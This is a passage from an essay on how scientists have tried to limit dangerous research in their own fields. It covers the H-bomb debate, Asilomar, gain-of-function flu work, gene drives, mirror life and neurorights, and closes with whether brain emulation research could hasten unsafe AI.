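According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the five AEC commissioners opposed a crash programme three to two. Truman appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer but could not see why the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told Johnson that the scientists were exceeding their jurisdiction by advising on strategy. The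 Joint Chiefs' own paper had largely persuaded Truman before his three advisers reported. On 31 January 1950 he met the three for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. Told that they could, he said, "In that case, we have no choice."

The committee's advice looks better in hindsight than it did to Truman. America tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, and the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed less than a year later. In *The Advisors*, the physicist Herbert York compared the two programmes and concluded that even if America had done nothing until that Soviet test, it would have had time to catch up, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. In his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the advice basically correct. The essay in the New York Review accepts York's technical case but doubts that any president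 could have survived politically if the Soviets had seemed to pull ahead.

York's comparison is about whether America would have been safe without its own crash programme, not whether the world could have avoided the hydrogen bomb. American restraint alone probably would not have prevented the bomb, since there is no sign that Stalin's government hesitated. An agreement by both countries not to test had a better chance, though no one knows whether Stalin would have accepted it. According to the New York Review essay, Fermi and Rabi had the essentials of such a ban, but nobody developed the idea or put it to Truman. Nobody asked the two physicists to elaborate, and they did not press the idea themselves. Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters.

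Many opponents came to terms with the decision. Times Higher Education's *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong* recounts that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, opposed the weapon on moral grounds but later agreed to work on it because the Russians were going to have it. Oppenheimer's opposition counted against him in the security investigation of 1953–54, which ended when the AEC withdrew his clearance and so removed him from the government's secret discussions.

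### Civilian control, Pugwash and the test ban

In the autumn of 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against a bill that they thought would give the army too much power over atomic research. In 1946 Congress passed a law creating the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with civilian commissioners. The campaign probably helped, but politicians had their own reasons for supporting civilian control. An extract from Wellerstein's 2025 book on Truman, published by CrimeReads, quotes the president telling AEC chairman David Lilienthal that he believed in a civilian commission because neither of them wanted to use the weapons again. He said this after the AEC was created, so it is weak evidence about 1946. Wellerstein also traces Truman's insistence on presidential control of the bomb to the president's shock at the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The hydrogen bomb decision later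 showed that civilian control had not put scientists in charge.

Rotblat moved into medical physics after the war and spent much of his time warning the public about nuclear weapons. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international affairs", which did not require the committee to judge how much they had achieved.

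The physicists' most plausible achievement is a contribution to the 1963 treaty in which America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists had worked out how to detect tests from a distance, at official talks in Geneva from 1958 and in private meetings such as Pugwash. Without that work, governments would have had little reason to trust a ban. But they agreed to one only after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and they used such tests to continue developing weapons. The number of nuclear weapons later fell far below its Cold War peak, but Glaser (2025) reports in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that it is now rising again.

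### Influence before and after a government commits itself

Physicists had the most control over nuclear research before the government took it over. In April 1940, when Szilard asked for help with secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and within three months they did. Five years later, Groves could defeat a petition by delaying it. Some physicists, especially Oppenheimer, still had access to the people in charge because of their expertise, but nobody had to follow their advice.

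The failure of 1939 shows that acting early is not enough. No government had yet committed itself to a bomb, but Szilard's plan to keep fission results secret needed the consent of independent laboratories in several countries, and any one of them could ruin it by publishing. The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 is a more serious problem for the view that insiders can change a field's direction before a government commits itself. Truman had not yet ordered a crash programme, and the opponents had about as much access to the government as scientists ever get, but they still lost. One could reply that America was already committed to staying ahead of the Soviet Union, but if a general rivalry counts as a commitment, almost any failure could be explained this way.

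The physicists' influence seems to have depended as much on what they asked for as on when they asked. In 1944 and 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi advised the government to pursue the hydrogen bomb after the war, and officials welcomed the advice. They met much more resistance when they argued against it in 1949. The test ban suggests that scientists can help limit a weapon long after governments have committed to it, if those governments have come to want a limit. Teller wanted more weapons, so he did not need the government to change its position. After Truman's decision, he successfully lobbied for a second weapons laboratory.

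## Case histories of biologists who sought limits on their own research

Nuclear physicists lost most of their control over their research once governments took it over. Biologists have mostly worked in universities, on public grants but not under military command, so they have had more freedom to set their own limits. Four of their attempts are well known, but these cases, like the physicists', don't show how often such attempts fail unnoticed.

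### Recombinant DNA, 1971–76

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, began a project on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. Berg's laboratory was learning to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. Mertz planned to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is widely used in laboratories.

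Mertz discussed the plan in the summer of 1971 on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where Robert Pollack, a young cancer researcher, heard about it. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, she already feared that such work could be a step towards eugenics. Pollack had a more immediate fear, that bacteria carrying tumour genes might get into people and give them cancer.

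Pollack phoned Berg and urged him not to do the experiment. He had no authority over Berg, who was far better known. Berg later told Discover that he was annoyed and told Pollack to go to hell. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes a politer conversation. In that account, Berg saw no reason for alarm because many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without falling ill, and some early polio vaccine had accidentally contained it with no apparent harm. In both accounts, Berg thought it over, decided he could not be certain the experiment was safe, and did not put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Pollack compared the situation to the days before the atomic bomb.

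That settled only one laboratory's experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy inserted genes, and biologists soon realised that the method would work with DNA from almost any organism. Berg gathered some of the field's leading figures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to discuss the risks. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider writing guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

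Scientists appear to have observed the pause worldwide, although nobody could have forced them to. Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939 had failed when one laboratory refused. The biologists had some advantages over him, since they weren't asking anyone to hide results, no war was approaching, and several of them had developed the methods and stood to lose a lot by waiting.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without rules. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that any recommendations would become law. The majority agreed to restart most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep a few experiments off limits. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets,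 and biological ones, chiefly strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on these proposals, and it relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Other critics have pointed out that the organisers limited the agenda to accidents, excluding biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Excluding weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The organisers could reply that biologists knew how to make a laboratory safer, and that a meeting of a few days could easily have failed if it had tried to settle everything. That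 is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but not of letting scientists decide alone, since most of the people who voted to restart the research wanted to do it themselves.

The rules had lasted nearly 50 years by August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards. Like the old rules, the new ones would bind only institutions that receive NIH money, according to NIH's comparison of the two (2026).

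The biologists clearly changed the limits their field works under. They delayed some of its research by a year or two but did not change its aims. It is much less clear that they prevented any harm, because no disaster followed when the NIH relaxed the rules. It is also unclear how much depended on Pollack. Mertz had doubts of her own, and Cohen and Boyer's method alarmed many other biologists in 1973, so without his call a similar debate might have begun about two years later.

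### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous, 2011–26

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passes from one person to another. The two virologists wanted to know which mutations might let it spread easily between people, so health officials could watch for them. Biologists call this kind of work gain-of-function research.

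An American biosecurity panel advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It later reversed its advice on Kawaoka's paper and, by a majority, on Fouchier's, and both appeared in 2012. Flu researchers paused the experiments for a year. Soon after they resumed, 22 virologists announced their interest in similar work on another deadly bird flu, H7N9 (Sylvester, 2014, *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*).

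Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, became the best-known critic. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical research written after the Nazi doctors' trial. They argued that experiments which endanger human life need benefits large enough to justify the risk, and that scientists should use safer methods if those would provide the same benefits. They also estimated the risk. Records from high-containment laboratories in America suggested about two infections of staff per thousand laboratory-years. If ten laboratories work for ten years at that rate, the chance of at least one infection is

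1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

An infected worker would not necessarily start an outbreak, and defenders of the research objected that the average was misleading because flu laboratories took extra precautions. But the argument didn't depend on a high probability, since the possible harm was a pandemic. The Guardian (2014) quoted one reply, that scientists were already doing many of the safer experiments on the critics' list. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, sided with Lipsitch and urged the flu researchers to be less defensive.

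That July, Lipsitch organised the Cambridge Working Group, 18 people who called for limits. CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* reports that most were laboratory scientists and epidemiologists. After mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at federal laboratories, the group wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories (Cambridge Working Group, 2014). It wanted scientists to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic viruses until there was a credible, quantitative comparison of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives, and it suggested starting with a modern version of Asilomar. Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research was essential for understanding disease and that existing rules already made it safe.

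In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The critics and the laboratory accidents probably both contributed to this decision, but there is no good way to tell how much each mattered. In *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued that the pause was right until a rigorous risk assessment existed. The government lifted it in December 2017 and set up a special review for the riskiest proposals, which examined only a handful of projects.

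Suspicion that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory made gain-of-function research a partisan issue in America, though scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The deadlines for the policy passed without its release, according to Reason (2025). The geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had briefly advised the NIH on the drafts, lost that role in August and complained publicly about the delay.

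The policy finally appeared in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. It bars federal money for research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously harm society. Borderline proposals go to a new independent panel. Scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Privately funded work remains legal, although institutions that take federal money must report it. Government agencies are supposed to issue detailed instructions by mid-November 2026.

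Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy, noting in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Lipsitch was less satisfied. He said in Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research.

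The NIH's record since the 2025 order gives Gronvall some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that 40 projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some of the others study antibodies and do not use pathogens directly.

Lipsitch and his allies had asked for a careful comparison of risks and benefits. Twelve years later they got a broad prohibition, which resulted more from a pandemic and an election than from their efforts. They had helped spread the idea of a limit but had little control over what politicians did with it.

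Lipsitch worked in infectious disease research, but he studied how epidemics spread and did not make the viruses himself. He was therefore largely an outsider to the experiments he wanted to stop, and the people who did them mostly opposed him.

### Kevin Esvelt and gene drives

A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that is passed to more than half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. The biologist Austin Burt proposed a way to build one in 2003, but the tools for cutting DNA at a chosen place were hard to adapt at the time. CRISPR, which arrived in 2012, was much easier to adapt.

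Kevin Esvelt, a young biologist at Harvard's Wyss Institute, realised that he could create a gene drive by inserting the CRISPR machinery itself into an animal's genome. If an animal inherits the drive from one parent, the machinery cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome. The animal then has two copies and passes the drive to all its offspring.

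A simplified calculation shows why this worried him. Suppose the copying never fails, the drive does no harm to its carriers, and animals mate at random. If q is the share of ordinary gene copies in one generation, the share in the next is q², because only an animal that inherits two ordinary copies can pass one on. If the drive starts at 1%, q is 0.99, and the drive's share rises above 99% within nine generations. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Real drives work less well because copying sometimes fails and animals evolve resistance, but a few escaped insects could still, in principle, alter a species.

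*Concerning RNA-Guided Gene Drives for the Alteration of Wild Populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues) described RNA-guided gene drives in July 2014, before anyone had reported building one, and set out ways to contain them and reverse their effects. On the same day, *Science* released a companion policy article led by a political scientist, *Regulating gene drives* (Oye, Esvelt and colleagues). Unlike Szilard, who had wanted to keep dangerous knowledge secret, Esvelt and his colleagues told everyone at once, including people who might use the idea carelessly.

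Esvelt and his colleagues' choice to speak publicly about CRISPR gene drives is easier to defend because others were close to developing the same method. According to The Scientist's *Reining in Gene Drives*, a team at the University of California, San Diego, described a working CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies in March 2015. If Esvelt had kept quiet, the world would probably have learned about the method from that experiment, about eight months later and without a prior warning.

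Esvelt and Ethan Bier, one of the San Diego biologists, then assembled 26 experts. According to the Wyss Institute, they included people from every major group known to be working on gene drives. In *Safeguarding gene drive experiments in the laboratory* (Akbari, Bellen and colleagues, 2015), the experts said they disagreed about which precautions were necessary, but they unanimously recommended combining several strict forms of confinement whenever possible. For example, a laboratory can study a tropical mosquito in a cold country, where any that escaped would die. It can also split the drive, so that the part that spreads lacks the gene for cutting DNA and soon dies out in the wild.

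No one organised opposition to the safeguards, probably because they cost little and let the research continue. They also proved practical. *Molecular safeguarding of CRISPR gene drive experiments* (2019) reported that two molecular methods of confinement worked in laboratory tests. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of someone changing how a field works before an accident. But the recommendations had no legal force, and they covered laboratory accidents rather than the harder question of whether to release a gene drive on purpose.

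### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make many of the reversed molecules, and some might become long-lasting drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down. No one has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

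For years some synthetic biologists considered a mirror cell an attractive long-term goal. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards one before helping to write a warning against it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and two Nobel laureates, published the warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists changed their minds because of their own analysis. Immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, which could infect people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. It could use fewer of the nutrients around it than ordinary bacteria can, but the scientists thought a robust strain might cope.

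The scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts to create them. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away.

Critics have mostly questioned the argument's timing and certainty. Huxiu reports that some scientists consider a ban premature. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might help it hide from immune systems but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Nobody can test these ideas directly without making the organism, so the disagreement may last.

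Institutions have responded quickly by the standards of science policy. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the danger of mirror organisms, and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine began a review. According to the same Russian-language report, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, and specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September. The most concrete step so far is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund.

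That ban covers only US federal funding, and no government has made it illegal to create mirror life. Three days after the policy came out, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Their research organisation, RAND, wants the United States to seek collective restraint, especially with China. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises RAND's reasoning. Some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell, and containment might become impossible as soon as one succeeds. If so, a rule that almost everyone follows would not be enough.

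### Why some warnings met less resistance

The four cases differ in several ways that might explain what happened:

| Case | When the warning came | Commercial stakes then | Who else could do the work | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Before most of the feared experiments | Small, but large within a few years | Many laboratories | Broad on a pause, weaker on rules |
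| Enhanced viruses | Mostly after the first experiments | Small | A limited number of specialised laboratories | Deeply divided |
| Gene drives | Before anyone reported a CRISPR drive | Small | Many laboratories with CRISPR | Unanimous among 26 experts on confinement |
| Mirror life | Probably ten years or more ahead | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | Nobody yet | Broad, with some doubts about a ban |

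Timing fits the outcomes of these cases best. Few people have built a career on an experiment that does not exist yet, so experts can agree more easily. By 2014 Fouchier, Kawaoka and others had staff, grants and reputations that depended on gain-of-function research, and Lipsitch was asking them to stop. An early warning may therefore be more effective partly because it makes agreement easier, so it is hard to separate the effects of timing and agreement.

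The number of laboratories able to do the work seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Many could have broken the 1974 pause, but a biologist who did would have gained a publication and angered the colleagues who reviewed his grants. Work on the enhanced viruses required rarer skills and expensive facilities, which should have made a limit easier to agree on, yet the dispute lasted more than a decade. The number of capable laboratories matters more if one violation is enough to cause a disaster, as it might be with mirror life.

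None of the cases is a good test of commercial pressure. Boyer signed the letter on recombinant DNA in 1974 and co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. If the biologists had waited three years, some of the signatories would have been asking their own companies to stop. Frontier AI companies earn billions of dollars from the systems that worry their staff, so they face a kind of commercial pressure that Berg did not.

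The warnings also differed in how much researchers would have to give up. Asilomar allowed most research to resume, Esvelt's safeguards made experiments slightly more awkward, and the mirror-life scientists gave up a distant ambition but kept the useful chemistry. Only the campaign against enhanced viruses asked active researchers to abandon a line of work they believed in, and it met by far the strongest resistance from colleagues. Biologists have mostly stopped work they could do without, so these cases don't show that they can easily stop dangerous research whenever they notice the danger early.

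### What the cases say about joining a field

There is no sign that any of the leading figures entered their field to make it less dangerous. Pollack studied cancer, Berg wanted to understand genes, and Lipsitch worked on epidemics. Esvelt was developing new methods of genetic engineering when he saw what one of them could do. Some of the mirror-life scientists had hoped to build the organism they later warned against. They became worried while already working in their fields, like the colleague who came to AI for the mathematics.

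The biosecurity specialists who helped write the mirror-life report and Nickels, who took a temporary role at the NIH because he wanted stricter rules, came closest to joining a field to reduce its dangers. But the specialists had chosen careers in preventing harm rather than building mirror cells, and Nickels briefly advised a funder without joining a virology laboratory. Their experience is more like a government adviser's than that of someone who takes a research job at an AI company.

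Colleagues may also have listened to Berg and Adamala because both were giving up experiments of their own. A scientist who joined the field to restrain it would give up less, so colleagues might discount her warning. But someone who was worried from the start might notice a danger sooner, as Mertz and Pollack did while Berg was still confident. The four cases include too few such people to show which effect is larger.

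Pollack's call is the most encouraging example for a junior scientist, since he needed no position of power to stop an experiment. But he was lucky that the person he phoned could cancel the work on his own authority and was willing to reconsider. Esvelt's influence would be harder to plan for. He could attach safeguards to CRISPR gene drives from the start because he had helped invent them, so a newcomer hoping to do the same might first have to hasten a new danger.

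## Case histories from neuroscience

Neuroscientists who worry about their own field have two dangers in mind. One is that companies, armies or governments will misuse tools that read or alter brain activity. The other is that knowledge of how the brain works will help someone build powerful AI before anybody knows how to make it safe. The first worry has led to a political campaign with visible results, while the second has led mostly to arguments about which parts of the brain to study first.

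### Rafael Yuste and the BRAIN Initiative

Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, helped create the tools he later warned about. In September 2011 he and his colleagues proposed to the Obama administration a 15-year project to develop ways to measure and map brain activity, with at least as much funding as the Human Genome Project. By his own account, published by CNIC, Spain's national centre for cardiovascular research, officials read the proposal the same day and loved it. Yuste (2013) explained in *The brain activity map* that he wanted to record the activity of complete brain circuits because what a circuit does depends on large numbers of neurons acting together.

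President Obama launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2013, and by late 2017 it had put more than $500 million of federal money into neurotechnology. Yuste and his colleagues probably deserve some credit for its existence and timing, but they did not decide what it would fund. A working group spent 14 months setting the priorities, held four workshops with invited experts and took comments from the public, according to *The BRAIN Initiative*, an account by members of the group. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) lists the seven resulting priorities, including "The Brain in Action", the closest to Yuste's proposal.

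Yuste traces his worries to an experiment in his own laboratory. In an interview for Coda Story's *Who owns the rights to your brain*, he said his group used lasers to record and change the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, to make the mice behave as if they were seeing something that wasn't there. A method that can do this in mice might one day put false images into a person's brain.

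Like Kevin Esvelt with gene drives, Yuste saw the danger in a method he was helping to invent. But Esvelt proposed safeguards before anyone had reported a working CRISPR gene drive, whereas Yuste began to campaign several years after the BRAIN Initiative started funding new tools.

### The call for neurorights

In May 2017, about 25 neuroscientists, engineers, doctors and ethicists met at Columbia to discuss possible abuses of neurotechnology. The group included people from Google and Kernel, a company that makes brain-recording devices. That November, *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) set out the group's concerns.

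The first was privacy, because advertisers and insurers could learn more about people from their brain activity than from their web searches. The second was identity and agency, the sense of being the author of one's own actions. The group described a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years and was no longer sure whether his behaviour towards other people came from the device, the illness or himself. It also feared that people would feel pressure to enhance their abilities, perhaps in a military arms race, and that engineers would build existing prejudices into the devices.

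Yuste and Goering wanted companies to treat brain data somewhat like donated organs, which people must actively choose to give and cannot sell. They proposed adding "neurorights" to human rights treaties, creating an international convention on prohibited uses, and strictly regulating military neurotechnology. They also wanted companies and laboratories to teach new staff ethics. They did not ask laboratories to stop developing neurotechnology, and warned that outright bans could drive some of it underground.

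The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, now promotes five rights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation and protection from bias. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno independently proposed a similar set in the same year as the Columbia group's article, as *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* notes. Scholars would therefore probably have discussed neurorights without Yuste, but it is less clear that politicians would have acted on them.

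### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

In 2019 Yuste spoke at Congreso Futuro, a public event organised by a committee of the Chilean Senate, and met the politicians in charge. *Neurorights in the Constitution*, by Chilean scholars who took part in what followed, quotes a description of his warning, according to which scientists could already find out what people feel and think, and what is in their unconscious minds, by looking at brain activity. If he put it that way, he exaggerated. Two years earlier he and Goering had written that researchers could interpret brain scans only at a rudimentary level, for example to tell that someone was thinking of a person rather than a car.

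Yuste spent the following months working with Chilean politicians and academics. Some objected that a new right would be redundant because the constitution already protected privacy. Congress went ahead, and in 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity and information derived from it in its constitution.

The first important test came from Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, who had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief on Girardi's side, writes in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that Girardi's free licence gave him no access to his own recordings. It also let Emotiv keep them and share them with third parties for purposes he had never specifically approved. In August 2023 the Supreme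 Court unanimously ordered the company to erase his data, according to Spichak's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (2025).

Few scientists in these case histories have achieved anything as concrete as a constitutional amendment they helped write. However, the ruling dealt with one customer's recordings and did not decide whether a laboratory may build a device that reads or alters the brain more effectively.

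### American state laws and UNESCO

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the campaign there has focused on the states. A Colorado neurologist named Pauzauskie raised the matter with his state representative, Cathy Kipp, at a fundraiser, according to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Kipp introduced a bill, and in April 2024 Colorado became the first state to protect brain data as sensitive information under its privacy law.

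California followed in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), a briefing for the Neurorights Foundation, lists the votes, the closest of which was 127 to 15 in Connecticut's lower house. The foundation worked on the first three laws but not on Connecticut's, which it attributes to its work in California. That is plausible because Connecticut's legislators were bringing their law into line with California's, but the foundation has an interest in saying so. Vermont and Delaware followed in 2026.

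The votes were so lopsided partly because the first laws required little. Collins reports that all four states considered and rejected wider bills that would also have protected conclusions drawn about people from other body sensors. Montana's law, for example, leaves out pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate. She advises other states not to try wider bills, because companies that use such data oppose them and both parties have resisted them. Yet Yuste and Goering had themselves pointed out in 2017 that the way people type can help reveal Parkinson's disease, so a company may be able to learn about someone's mind without measuring the brain.

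Delaware's law also covers inferences from other information when a business uses them to reveal a sensitive characteristic, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Consumer Privacy and Data-Breach Law Updates*. It takes effect in January 2027, so it is too early to say how companies will respond.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took a similarly broad view in 2025. Its member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation that calls for stronger protection of brain data and any data from which someone could infer a mental state. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) points out that two days later India issued new data protection rules with no special category for brain data. Officials had presumably finished drafting those rules before the vote, so the omission doesn't show that India rejected the recommendation,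 but it does show how little a recommendation compels governments to do.

### The case against neurorights

Some legal scholars think the campaign was a mistake. Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, argued that nobody should adopt the proposed rights and that lobbying for them should stop. He accepted that some uses of neurotechnology raise human rights concerns, but thought lawyers should deal with them by developing existing rights. He also thought the campaigners exaggerate how special the brain is and pay too little attention to legal scholarship.

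He also objected to "rights inflation", the habit of calling everything morally desirable a human right. *On Neurorights* warns that if the list keeps growing, people may start to see all human rights, including the most basic ones, as mere wishes. Yuste told Spichak that some of the criticism was "poorly informed".

The Emotiv case gives the critics some support, because ordinary privacy law could in principle have dealt with Girardi's complaint that a company had kept his personal data and could pass it on without proper consent. The critics' argument is weaker against the American state laws, which mostly add one category to an existing list and create no new human right. The foundation says legislators had left brain data out largely because they hadn't thought of it.

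### Changes in law and changes in laboratories

Yuste's campaign has changed the law in several places, but that doesn't show that it has changed the direction of neuroscience. Most of these laws control what companies do with their customers' data, and all of them allow laboratories to keep building better ways to read and alter brains.

Someone from Kernel had belonged to the group behind the 2017 article. Kernel's chief executive, Ryan Field, told Bloomberg Law for *Brain Data Companies Brace for Patchwork of Privacy Regulations* that he would wait until someone accused the company of breaking a rule and then respond. He had stayed away from the privacy laws because Kernel sells its helmets to researchers and not to consumers, though he said he had built the company's research around consent. Other companies are already preparing to comply with the laws.

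Muñoz expects the new laws to also affect how university researchers gather, share and reuse brain data, partly because each state defines the data differently. He wants governments to regulate harmful uses, whatever the source of the data, so that basic research can continue. If he is right about the effects, the laws will change the limits on neuroscientists' work and perhaps slow some projects, but they won't change the questions neuroscientists ask.

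Yuste's clearest effect on what laboratories study came earlier, when he helped persuade the government to fund better recording tools. That work also gave him the standing to advise senators.

### Curtis Bell's pledge

In 2010 Curtis Bell, a retired senior scientist at Oregon Health and Science University, asked his colleagues to sign a pledge against using neuroscience for torture or aggressive war. According to *Socially Responsible Science* (Darnovsky, 2010), those who signed promised to learn about applications of their work that "violate basic human rights or international law" and to "refuse to knowingly participate" in them. *Neuroscience and war* (Choccy, 2010) notes that groups of psychologists, anthropologists and psychiatrists had already tried to distance their professions from the military. Neuroscientists were slower to do so, partly because their field was younger and had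 fewer direct uses in war.

A pledge can hold back a weapon's development if so many capable people sign it that the army cannot find enough staff. A junior researcher can also refuse more easily by pointing to a public promise that respected colleagues share. Joseph Rotblat had no such support when he left Los Alamos.

Counting signatures would not show whether the pledge worked, because the people most willing to sign would probably have refused military work anyway. Better evidence would be a military project that lost staff, or a scientist who turned down a contract, because of the pledge.

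The pledge's wording also permits a wide range of work. In 2017 DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a project to develop a wireless implant that could record from a million electrodes and stimulate up to 100,000 neurons. It aimed to get the medical regulator's approval for the device within four years. A signer could join that project in good conscience, because the pledge rules out certain uses but not military funding. An interrogator might use the project's discoveries years later without the scientist having knowingly taken part.

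### How brain research could speed up AI

The second danger concerns whole brain emulation, and it doesn't depend on anyone misusing a device. Emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Some people hope to reach advanced AI this way, and the idea appeals to some who worry about AI, because a copy of a decent person might keep that person's values.

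The argument against funding brain emulation to make AI safer is that the research could bring a more dangerous kind of AI closer. To emulate a brain, researchers need to find out how neurons store information and learn from experience. They may well understand some of these mechanisms long before they can copy a whole brain. An AI company could then use the mechanisms in a system of its own design, with a brain's ability to learn but none of a person's concern for others.

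One reply is that emulation might need very little understanding. With good enough scanners and computers, engineers could copy a brain as a photocopier copies a page in a language nobody can read. But they would still have to know which details to copy, and they would probably learn a good deal about how brains work from testing the result.

History can support either side. Yuste and Goering wrote in 2017 that the artificial neural networks of the time drew on models of brain circuits more than 50 years old, and that networks based on better knowledge of the brain would almost certainly be much more powerful. If they were right, neuroscience could still greatly advance AI. But one could also conclude that AI engineers had made great progress while ignoring half a century of brain research, and might keep doing so.

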